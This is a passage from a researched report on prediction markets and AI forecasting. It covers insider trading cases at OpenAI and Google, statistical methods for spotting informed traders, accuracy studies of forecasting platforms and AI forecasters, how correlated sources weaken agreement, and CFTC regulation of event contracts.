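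The best test for a suspicious price is to compare it with the price of the same bet elsewhere, a comparison that exposed the Romney trader. This works less well for AI forecasts because platforms word their questions differently. A ten-point gap between two AGI forecasts could arise because someone pushed one of them, or because one question requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

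## Trading on inside information from AI companies

A price on an AI question can also jump because the buyer already knows the answer. Staff at an AI company learn a model's launch date before the public does, and they can profit by trading a contract on that date. Unlike manipulation, insider trading usually moves the price towards the truth, so some people in the industry have welcomed insiders.

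### OpenAI

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. OpenAI investigated internally and didn't name the employee. This is the best-supported case at an AI developer because the employer itself concluded that the misuse had happened, but it doesn't show how much the trades moved prices.

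The other OpenAI cases rest on trading records. Anyone can follow a Polymarket wallet's trades on the blockchain without knowing who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as likely to reflect knowledge from inside OpenAI. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

Trading on the launch of OpenAI's web browser in 2025 shows the kind of pattern the firm looks for. Thirteen wallets with no earlier activity opened within 40 hours of the unveiling and together bet $309,486 on the launch date, or about $24,000 each. New wallets alone are not suspicious, since Polymarket gained 1.72 million trading accounts from 2023 to 2025, an average of about 2,600 every 40 hours. It is harder to explain why 13 unconnected people would bet that much on the same date, though they may have acted on a public rumour.

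In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that the company would release a new model by 13 December, and four of them made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. In November 2023, a new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The Altman bet is weak evidence of insider trading, because newspapers were already reporting talks about bringing him back.

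The 77 positions are also weak evidence of insider trading without a count of the equally new wallets that made equally large bets on OpenAI and lost, because a search limited to winners would find some even if nobody had inside information.

### Google and the first US indictment

The largest known case at an AI developer concerns search data rather than AI models. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between 15 October and 4 December 2025, on markets about Google's search data, and made about $1.2 million. He allegedly got the answers from an internal tool with a "Google Confidential" banner.

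OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that one of the staffer's bets was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025, an outcome other traders gave almost no chance. The FBI identified the account by tracing its cryptocurrency payments, Fortune (2026) reported. These remain allegations. In July the staffer's lawyers told the judge they were considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

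Google said the tool was open to all its employees, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*, so any of them could be an insider on a question like this. Cases involving AI release dates have been smaller so far because AI markets are small, and a trader can win only what others stake.

The first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market had come a month earlier. On 23 April prosecutors accused Gannon Van Dyke, an Army master sergeant who had helped plan the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, of making about $410,000 from 13 Polymarket trades. He pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg Government, *Soldier Pleads Not Guilty to Insider Trading on Maduro Raid*, 2026). In October the judge, who had set the trial for December, was still considering whether his bets counted as insider trading (Fisher, *Manhattan judge considers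 whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, 2026).

### Finding informed traders in the records

Few insider trading cases reach a court, so estimates of how common it is come from statistics. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir produced the broadest estimate, and *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. They score each pairing of a wallet and a market on five features: the bet's size relative to other people's bets, its size relative to the trader's usual bets, its profit, how soon before the event the trader placed it, and whether all the trades went in one direction. They flagged about 210,000 pairings on Polymarket, with total profits of about $143 million. The flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would predict.

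The $143 million is best read as an upper limit on what this method can find. It averages about $680 per pairing, which looks more like many ordinary good bets than like the Google case. Profit is one of the five features, so flagged trades are bound to look profitable. A trader who reads the news faster than others or studies a subject well will also score highly without any inside information.

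Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested whether each account was skilled or lucky. They simulated 10,000 alternative histories for each account, keeping the events, sizes, prices and times of its real trades but randomly switching buying and selling. They called an account a skilled winner if its real profit was higher than in 95% of these histories. Only 3.14% of accounts qualified, and their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final result.

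A 95% cut-off classifies one in twenty traders with no skill as skilled, so the number of accounts that pass is weak evidence of skill by itself. Stronger evidence is that 44% of the accounts that looked skilled on one set of events also looked skilled on events held back for checking, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone.

But the test measures skill, and as Nechepurenko points out, a trader who is good at pricing basketball bets looks the same as one trading on classified information. The test also covers only accounts that have traded on at least ten events, so it misses an insider who opens an account, makes one bet and stops trading.

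Gómez-Cram and colleagues use a separate rule to flag new accounts that trade on a single event, with enough money and profit, and then become inactive. It flagged 1,950 accounts, including three that traded on the Maduro raid. The profit of the main Maduro account matches the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. That match is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of the other flagged accounts belong to innocent traders.

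Most of the accounts the rule flagged could easily be innocent, even if it wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary trader in a thousand. Suppose 500 of the 1.72 million accounts belonged to insiders and the rule caught 400 of them. If it also flagged nine in every 10,000 of the remaining accounts, it would flag 1,948 altogether, almost exactly the published number, and about four out of five would be innocent. The 500 and the error rate are invented for illustration.

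The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) has the same difficulty. The group sorted 12,355 wallets that had made bets of at least $2,500, placed within an hour, on outcomes priced at 35% or less. It labeled 556 of them potential insiders because their owners tended to open an account, win a long shot, and often cash out and disappear. According to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026), 152 of these wallets that were active in military markets made $8 million and won 97.2% of the time. Because the group selected wallets partly for winning long shots, the 97.2% is not independent proof of insider trading.

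### Measuring how early a price moved

The remaining approach ignores wallets and looks at the price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, defines an information leakage score, which is the share of a price's total movement that happened before the news became public:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price).

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, computed a leakage score for a $269 million Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026. The contract opened at 25 cents, stood at 33.5 cents a minute before the event, and paid $1. The score is the share of that total rise that came before the event, which is 8.5 ÷ 75, or 11%. Nechepurenko doesn't treat the 11% as a measure of insider trading, though it looks like a mild leak.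 The price had been falling for a day before the event, and it dropped almost to zero afterwards because traders doubted that the raid met the contract's wording.

The method is hard to apply at scale. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) could score only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets, and only 12 of those scores held steady when the assumed time of the news changed. Of 32 markets linked to publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading, only one was usable. For many of the others, nobody could say exactly when the event had happened, because the questions depended on the meaning of words like "strike" or "custody".

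Most documented cases involve contracts of the form "Will X happen by this date?", as do most bets on model releases. The price of such a contract should drift down every day that X doesn't happen. A late release therefore gives a negative score even if nobody traded on inside information, and the drift can hide early insider trading. Model launches have a precise time, so this method should suit them better than wars. But when Nechepurenko estimated how quickly events follow the opening of such markets, he had only five markets about company announcements, which is too few to correct for the drift in AI markets.

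Together, these methods provide good evidence that some people on Polymarket trade on inside information, since chance doesn't explain the patterns and one flagged account matches an account described in an indictment. They can't measure how much of the money involved came from insiders, and none of them gives a figure for AI companies.

### Whether insiders make a forecast better

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has argued that the market "creates this financial incentive to divulge information". If a price is meant to be accurate, an employee who knows the launch date and buys contracts makes it more accurate. His argument is strongest for secrets that the public would benefit from knowing early.

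Insider trading on AI releases makes prices more accurate only late in a contract's life. If a contract runs for 60 days and insiders start buying 40 hours before the launch, the price is more accurate for under 3% of that time, and readers would have learned the answer soon anyway. In the Google case, the public could have learned a celebrity ranking a few weeks early.

The harm to everyone else's trading lasts longer. *ForesightFlow* cites the standard explanation, by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. Suppose an event has even odds, and 10% of traders know the outcome while the rest buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of orders will be purchases of YES; if it isn't, 45% will be. A market maker should therefore put the chance at 55% after a buy order and 45% after a sell order. To avoid losing money, she has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. The ten-cent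 gap equals the share of insiders.

Ordinary traders pay the gap between the buying and selling prices each time they trade, so some leave. If half leave, insiders make up 18% of the market and the gap grows to 18 cents. With a gap that wide, Polymarket would also display the price of the last trade, which may be out of date.

Some of the traders who leave would have spent weeks working out whether a model is likely to launch this year, and their research affects the price most when the launch is still months away. Coplan's defenders could cite the finding that 3.14% of accounts drive most of the price. This supports letting skilled people trade, but most of their skill may come from using public information.

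Inside trades also reveal secrets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that if speculators can spot an insider's bet and act on it at once, so can foreign armies and intelligence agencies. Landymore (2026) describes this worry in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. An AI company has less at stake than an army, but a competitor that sees new wallets betting on a Thursday launch can move its own launch up to Wednesday.

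David Szakonyi, who co-founded the collective, cautioned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, according to Inkl. A manipulator with no inside knowledge could therefore open a few new wallets, bet on one date as an insider would, and let the copiers push the price further with their own money.

For AI policy, the worst problem is that some insiders can change the outcome they bet on. Suppose a manager who helps decide when a model ships spends $9,000 on 30,000 YES contracts for a release by Friday. The contracts pay $30,000 if the model ships on time and nothing if it doesn't. On Thursday, a safety test gives a worrying result that would take a week to investigate. The manager now has a financial reason to call the result minor. No such case is known, and the reported OpenAI bets appear to come from people who knew a release date but didn't set it. But a $9,000 bet would be small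 next to the $309,486 placed on the browser.

A ban on insiders makes release-date forecasts somewhat less accurate in the last days before a launch. This is still worthwhile, because the forecasts are least useful then and the ban protects both the outside forecasters and the safety decision.

### What a release-date price can tell a policymaker

An official can still learn from these prices if she treats a sudden move as a clue. Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance that a company will release a model by Friday. Assume that insiders cause a jump before half of releases, and that rumours or copied bets cause a similar jump one time in ten when no release is coming. The chance of a release then rises to 68% if the price jumps and falls to 19% if it doesn't. The absence of a jump is fairly weak evidence against a release, since half of releases happen without one.

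These rates are made up, and the research on AI markets is too thin to supply real ones. The example still shows why it would be a mistake to treat a market price of 90% as the probability after a jump in price. She should check whether the money came from many established accounts or a few new ones, and whether a rumour was already public.

A price moved by insider trading is most useful for checking a company's statements. If a developer tells a regulator that a launch is months away and new wallets start betting that it will happen next week, it's reasonable for the regulator to call the developer. The price doesn't show what the model can do or whether it passed its safety tests. It also helps little with questions about 2030, since no employee knows the answer yet. The exception is a contract on a company's own statement, such as whether OpenAI will announce AGI, because insiders could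 know the answer days ahead.

### Rules for staff

OpenAI forbids employees from "using confidential OpenAI information for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal memo. Google relies on general confidentiality and ethics policies. Spagnuolo had certified that he understood them, and Google called his alleged bets a serious breach. According to The Information, more technology companies were extending their share-trading rules to prediction markets by December 2025. Parisi reports in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* that human-resources experts now recommend specific policies and training.

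OpenAI's rule bans the use of confidential information, so an employee who bets on an OpenAI launch can claim to have relied on a public rumour. A rule against any bet on the employer's own products would be easier to enforce, because the company would only need to show that the employee placed the bet. Neither rule covers customers who get a model weeks early, though their contracts may forbid such bets.

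Employers also can't see who owns a Polymarket wallet, and in the Google case it took the FBI to connect one to a person. Kalshi can identify traders more easily because it knows its customers' names. It suspended an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast after he traded about $4,000 on markets about his employer with almost perfect success at long odds, Michigan Public reported.

Recruited panels raise the same question in a milder form. LEAP rewards accuracy, and some of its experts work in the AI industry. A panellist who used an unreleased benchmark score to answer a question about that benchmark would arguably be using confidential information for personal gain, and readers could not detect this from LEAP's published median.

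## Accuracy records and the independence of forecasts

The failures described so far would matter less if the platforms' forecasts were usually right. The largest test of their accuracy appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2026. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University compared 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus with the outcomes.

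### A million resolved forecasts

The data covered ten years, twelve subject areas and waiting times from a few hours to several years, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). One outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was right, so the team tested calibration. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract that Tabarrok (2026) quotes with approval in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The pattern held on all four platforms and in many of the subject areas.

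Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen. A site that gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is a site that gives 90% to 250 of the events, of which 225 happen, and 10% to the other 750, of which 75 happen. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.09 (lower is better), and only the second site shows which events are more likely. Gilead's team found that forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, they improved mainly because forecasters got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. An early forecast can therefore be well calibrated but give a reader little information beyond how often events of that kind occur.

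The errors were systematic in the areas that matter most to governments. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms gave probabilities that were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled test. If a platform gives a 40% probability to each of 500 technology events and 500 election events, and 150 of the technology events and 250 of the election events happen, the pooled rate matches the forecast exactly, although the forecasts for each group were off by ten percentage points.

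*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, time to resolution and trade size, warns about this kind of pooling. It also finds that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets were associated with prices compressed toward 50%, so a large trade there doesn't indicate a more accurate price. Opposite errors can also cancel within a single subject. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that pooling low-priced contracts with high-priced ones, or early forecasts with those made just before the event, can hide such errors.

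Frightening news may partly explain the high probabilities. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for a hantavirus pandemic being declared that year was 19%, and that it later fell to 5%. The fall doesn't prove that 19% was too high, since traders had learned more by then. But some researchers doubt that markets forecast disease outbreaks well, and a market on an AI disaster would be more like one on a pandemic than one on an election.

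The team's claims became more modest before publication. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, concluded that "the future may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract describes the forecasts as informative but giving no certainty about individual events, which fits the results better.

A calibration test also can't rank platforms that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* uses the better method of matching questions, and reports that its superforecasters beat Polymarket on 25 central-bank decisions. Good Judgment sells those forecasts, and 25 is a small sample. If two forecasters were equally good and each had an even chance of coming closer on any decision, a given one would come closer on at least 17 of the 25 about one time in twenty.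 Central banks also react to the same inflation, so the 25 decisions provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would.

### The record on AI

The best evidence on forecasts about AI comes from a survey that asked 421 people what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Ajeya Cotra finished third even though her revenue forecast was far too low. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

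| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
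| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear miss on Cybench. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. The revenue forecast was the worst. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

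The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in four areas. Respondents gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are weak evidence of the respondents' accuracy, and the fourth, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

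Half of these respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. If even they underestimated revenue by half, more sceptical groups probably did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that pattern over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic.

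Todd says he was among those who expected progress to be too slow. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In the summer of 2025, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that models would score 75% by 2030. If both scores cover the same set of problems, models passed 75% more than three years before that date.

This evidence is weaker than the same number of independent misses would be. Benchmark scores and AI revenue both depend on how fast AI improves, so one unexpectedly fast year pushes every outcome above its forecast. A slow year could make the same forecasters look too optimistic on all of them.

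The evidence on AI and Gilead's finding that platforms set probabilities too high on technology can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the questions differ. A typical technology question is whether a named product will appear by a certain date, and products are often late. The AI questions above are mostly about how high a number will rise. The survey also overestimated public concern about AI, so an official shouldn't simply shift every AI forecast upwards.

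### Why short questions say little about distant ones

Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi is old enough to have resolved a question that ran for more than about six years, so neither can yet have the long-range accuracy record needed to judge forecasts of AI in 2040.

The questions that have resolved are also a biased sample. Suppose a platform opens 100 questions in 2025, each asking whether something will happen by 2035. Each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. After one year, about three questions have resolved YES and the rest are still open. A researcher who downloads only the resolved questions sees that every event given a 30% chance happened, and concludes that the forecasts were far too low, although they were exactly right. Questions about AI milestones with distant deadlines have the same bias, because those about milestones reached early resolve first. The survey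 that Epoch AI reviewed avoids the problem because all its questions concerned the end of 2025.

A year's results can help us judge between two views of the future only if those views predicted different things for that year. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts for 2025 than the others, but Epoch AI found that the two groups scored about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck. A minister therefore can't use the 2025 scores to decide which group to believe about 2040.

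Accuracy records are also harder to use for rare events, because it takes more resolved questions to tell small probabilities apart. If events that a forecaster puts at 70% do happen 70% of the time, the forecaster needs about 84 resolved questions for the record to differ from 60% by twice the sampling error. Distinguishing 2% from 1% by the same standard takes nearly 800. No one will ever have 800 resolved questions on AI catastrophe, so a platform's record can't show whether LEAP's 1% estimate for 2030 under rapid progress should have been 2%.

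Older long-range predictions don't fill the gap, because many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which doesn't define how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote an essay in August 2021 that is a rare example of a five-year AI forecast that has now come due. He evaluates it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Even an accurate essay by one person can't establish the calibration of a platform that publishes probabilities.

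Forecasts in shorter personal records do come due, but there are few of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten forecasts for the end of the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect five of the ten to come true, but any total from three to seven would be unsurprising. The person who made the forecasts delegated much of the scoring to AI models, so the models helped judge forecasts about what AI can do.

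### When several platforms agree

A reader who can't check a forecast against the outcome may check it against other forecasts. If five sources all put an event near 70%, how strongly their agreement supports that figure depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose there are n sources, each with errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one source's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the average error is

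(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m fully independent sources it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources (5 ÷ 4.2). If each source is typically off by 10 points, their average is off by about 9.2 points, compared with about 4.5 for five independent sources. Adding more sources barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent sources cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

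| Correlation of errors | 5 sources count as | 50 sources count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Correlation between sources greatly affects how much confidence their combined evidence justifies. If a reader starts from even odds and each of five sources has evidence that alone justifies 70%, together they justify almost 99% when their evidence is independent, but only about 73% when its correlation is 0.8. Pushing an average forecast away from 50%, which Good Judgment's team did successfully in IARPA's tournament, is therefore risky when the forecasters share evidence.

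The formula assumes that all the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is never quite true. The relevant correlation, ρ, is between the sources' errors rather than their forecasts, since two excellent sources will often agree because both are right. Nobody can measure ρ on a question about 2040 until it resolves, so a reader has to judge it from how the forecasts were produced.

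There are good reasons to expect a high correlation between the platforms' AI forecasts. The platforms draw on some of the same people. LEAP recruits superforecasters from Good Judgment's list, and people with ties to effective altruism are overrepresented on its panel. Epoch AI describes the views of the 2025 survey's respondents as fairly common in the AI safety community, which overlaps with effective altruism. Several platforms have also had the same main funder.

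The forecasters also see the same figures, as LEAP's respondents did before answering the electricity question, so one wrong figure can push many answers in the same direction.

Traders link the markets. If YES costs 43 cents on Kalshi and NO costs 50 cents on Polymarket for the same event, anyone can buy both for 93 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. These trades bring the prices together, except for a gap that reflects fees and the risk that the platforms resolve the question differently. Equal prices therefore don't amount to two separate judgments. Play-money markets probably work in a similar way. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold, traders reversed more of the experimental price changes within a week when Metaculus had the same question, which suggests that some of them looked up the forecast there.

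When traders in a small market copy prices from another market, the small market is harder to distort for long, because they can move its price back toward the one they copy. But someone who distorts the price in the market everyone copies can move several published figures at once.

Organisers can limit copying by collecting each respondent's answer before showing them anyone else's, and readers can limit the damage by noting when each forecast was made. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors the state of US democracy, handles this well. It displays five sets of forecasts, from the group's experts, the Metaculus community and three companies that sell AI forecasts (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), and warns that their dates and coverage differ.

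### How good AI forecasters are

AI forecasters matched skilled humans in 2026, at least on short questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. A few months earlier, LEAP's median superforecaster had expected AI to beat skilled humans on the test in 2028. That forecast now looks late, although AI has probably only matched them so far.

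The Metaculus Cup, an open contest, is a more direct test because people and programs compete on the same questions. An AI forecaster from Preseen finished third in the spring contest. On 20 August, a program called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in these results, although a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

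Metaculus also runs FutureEval, which compares AI forecasters with paid professionals. According to *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus gave the professionals a third of the AI forecasters' questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI forecasters. The questions included the average US petrol price in April and where March would rank among the warmest on record. The professionals won in spring and were still ahead in the Summer 2026 results, but by only 0.26 points on Metaculus's scale, which could be chance.

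In the summer contest, the combined forecast of all 274 AI forecasters did worse than that of the best ten. The formula helps explain why. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters count as 1.8 independent sources and 274 count as 2.0. The other 264 do almost nothing to cancel errors, so including them makes the combined forecast worse if they are even modestly less accurate than the top ten. Weak entries could produce the same result without much correlation. If Metaculus picked the ten by their scores in that same contest, some of their advantage was also luck.

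There are two reasons to expect correlated errors among AI forecasters. Most are built on a leading model, as Alexander describes, so many competing products run on the same few models. Their builders also learn the same methods. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners in the Fall 2025 contest combined several forecasts, and that programs that used more research services tended to score higher.

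Another widespread method stretches or shrinks a program's probabilities using a curve fitted to its past results. This improved the programs' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, a useful gain. But the curve is fitted to questions that resolve within months. There is no reason to think it suits a question about AI in 2040, and if several companies apply it there, they will share any error it introduces.

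There is still a serious case that AI forecasters add independence. A program has no colleagues to impress and no place in the AI safety community, and it can read far more than a panellist who spends 44 minutes on a survey. It can also forecast without seeing anyone else's answer if the organiser cuts off access, as Metaculus did with the professionals' forecasts. However, a language model learns from text that people wrote, including years of forecasts that underestimated AI, and it may well repeat that mistake in a confident and well-researched form.

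How much a reader gains by averaging AI forecasts with a human panel's depends on how many programs the reader adds and which models they run on. Suppose a human panel is typically off by 10 points, an AI forecaster is equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two is off by about 8.7 points. If the reader adds a second AI forecaster built on the same model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first program's and 0.5 with the panel's, the average of all three is still off by about 8.7 points. These correlations are invented, but someone could measure the real ones using the questions that both professionals and programs answer in FutureEval.

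Trading could make forecasts even less independent. Some AI forecasters trade on Kalshi, and any with internet access can look up its prices. If one program's bets raise a price from 43 to 50 cents and a second program treats the new price as evidence, the second program's forecast rises too. A policy analyst who then compares the market with the second program sees two sources that agree, although both rose because of the first program's judgment.

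## What the law requires of platforms

US federal law treats an event contract as a derivative, like a contract to deliver wheat at an agreed price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has therefore overseen prediction markets for more than two decades, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* (2026). The CFTC's rules apply to platforms that sell contracts, so they don't cover Metaculus or the LEAP panel.

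### Federal licences and duties

According to the law firm Cahill (2026), any platform that offers event contracts to the public must register with the CFTC as an exchange. The company that clears the trades and holds the money must register separately as a clearing house. Both must follow the "core principles" of the Commodity Exchange Act.

An exchange may list only contracts that aren't readily susceptible to manipulation. It must monitor trading, enforce its own rules, publish prices and volume daily, and keep its records for at least five years. A clearing house must have enough resources to survive a default, and must hold customers' money in a way that minimises the risk of loss or delay. Intrade had made its customers a similar promise, but no regulator was checking its bank account.

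Exchanges decide for themselves whether a contract meets the manipulation standard. They certify to the CFTC that a new contract complies with the law and can usually open trading the next business day. The agency can object, but it doesn't approve each contract in advance.

The manipulation standard is the duty that matters most for AI forecasts because many AI questions depend on one leaderboard reading or one company's decision. The CFTC has issued an advisory on contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*. In September 2026 it also warned platforms that they must deal with the extra manipulation risk before listing contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports. A contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI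 carries the same manipulation risk because a few people control the wording. It isn't clear whether the CFTC would treat a company's press release like a politician's speech.

The agency also faces pressure over how exchanges settle disputes. In April, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) sent the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, a letter asking how the agency enforces the fair resolution of bets. The letter cited markets on military action whose outcomes depended on the meaning of "invasion" or "control".

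### The 2026 rule proposal

Under the Act, the CFTC may also block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Its current Rule 40.11 bans all five kinds outright. Cahill notes that this skips the public-interest analysis that the Act appears to require.

The CFTC withdrew an earlier proposal on event contracts in February 2026, according to the timeline in Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. It issued a new proposal on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), and published it on 12 June as *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The new proposal would replace the flat ban with a review of each contract's merits.

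According to Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC would consider whether a contract helps people hedge or discover prices, whether it produces useful information, and whether it gives anyone a perverse incentive. Contracts on terrorism, assassination or war would very likely stay banned. The CFTC would have 10 days to select a self-certified contract for review, and the review could last up to 90 days. The CFTC took comments on the proposal until 27 July, and Rule 40.11 applies until a final rule replaces it.

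Most AI contracts fall outside the five categories under either version. For example, a market on which company will have the best model involves no war or crime. But a market on whether terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon is already barred. A market on whether an AI system will cause a deadly accident doesn't clearly belong to any category, so an exchange could probably list it today.

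The proposal's information factor is the part of these rules that comes closest to protecting people who read prices without trading, but it would only help determine whether a contract is allowed. An exchange would have no duty to tell readers that a price is stale, thinly traded or distorted by a four-year wait.

### Polymarket's settlement and return

In January 2022 Polymarket paid $1.4 million to settle CFTC charges that it had operated an unregistered derivatives market, and agreed to block US customers. Many Americans got around the ban, according to *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026). Polymarket returned to the US by buying QCEX, an exchange that already had a licence. Its founder called the CFTC's clearance a "green light to go live", according to Front Office Sports' *Polymarket Moves Closer to Reentering the U.S*. In late 2025 CFTC staff removed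 a condition that had kept brokers out, and US trading restarted at the end of that year.

Polymarket's executives say the US exchange is kept separate from the international one. Sweet reports that the company has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Seeks CFTC Blessing to Bring Main Exchange Back to US* (April 2026) reported that the company had talked with CFTC officials about lifting the ban on US customers using the international exchange. For now, a percentage attributed only to "Polymarket" could come from either exchange, and only the US one has the duties described above.

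The CFTC is investigating Polymarket again, according to June 2026 reports by Bloomberg and CNBC cited in The Defiant's *CFTC Expands Polymarket Probe to Staged Trades and Fake Wins*. The inquiry began with questions about paid influencers and now reportedly covers staged trades and fabricated winning bets. The staged trades could have changed the prices that readers saw if they reached a real order book. If they appeared only in promotional videos, they misled potential customers but didn't affect the forecasts. The reports don't establish that Polymarket broke the law.

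The New York Times' *U.S. Begins Investigating Polymarket, a Test of a Key Regulator* reports that in 2025 the CFTC overruled its enforcement attorneys and ended a separate inquiry into whether Polymarket was illegally serving US customers.

The CFTC normally has five commissioners, but in October 2026 Selig was the only one. That month Bloomberg reported that one of his senior advisers had told staff to retract a referral about suspiciously timed oil trades. An agency official said the CFTC had chosen a broader investigation, which was continuing. Gouker (2026), in *What The Heck Is Going On At The CFTC?*, notes that none of this proves political influence over enforcement, but he thinks it raises fair questions about the agency's independence. These duties protect people who rely on a prediction market only as far as the CFTC is willing to enforce them, and a single commissioner currently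 decides that.

### The fight with the states

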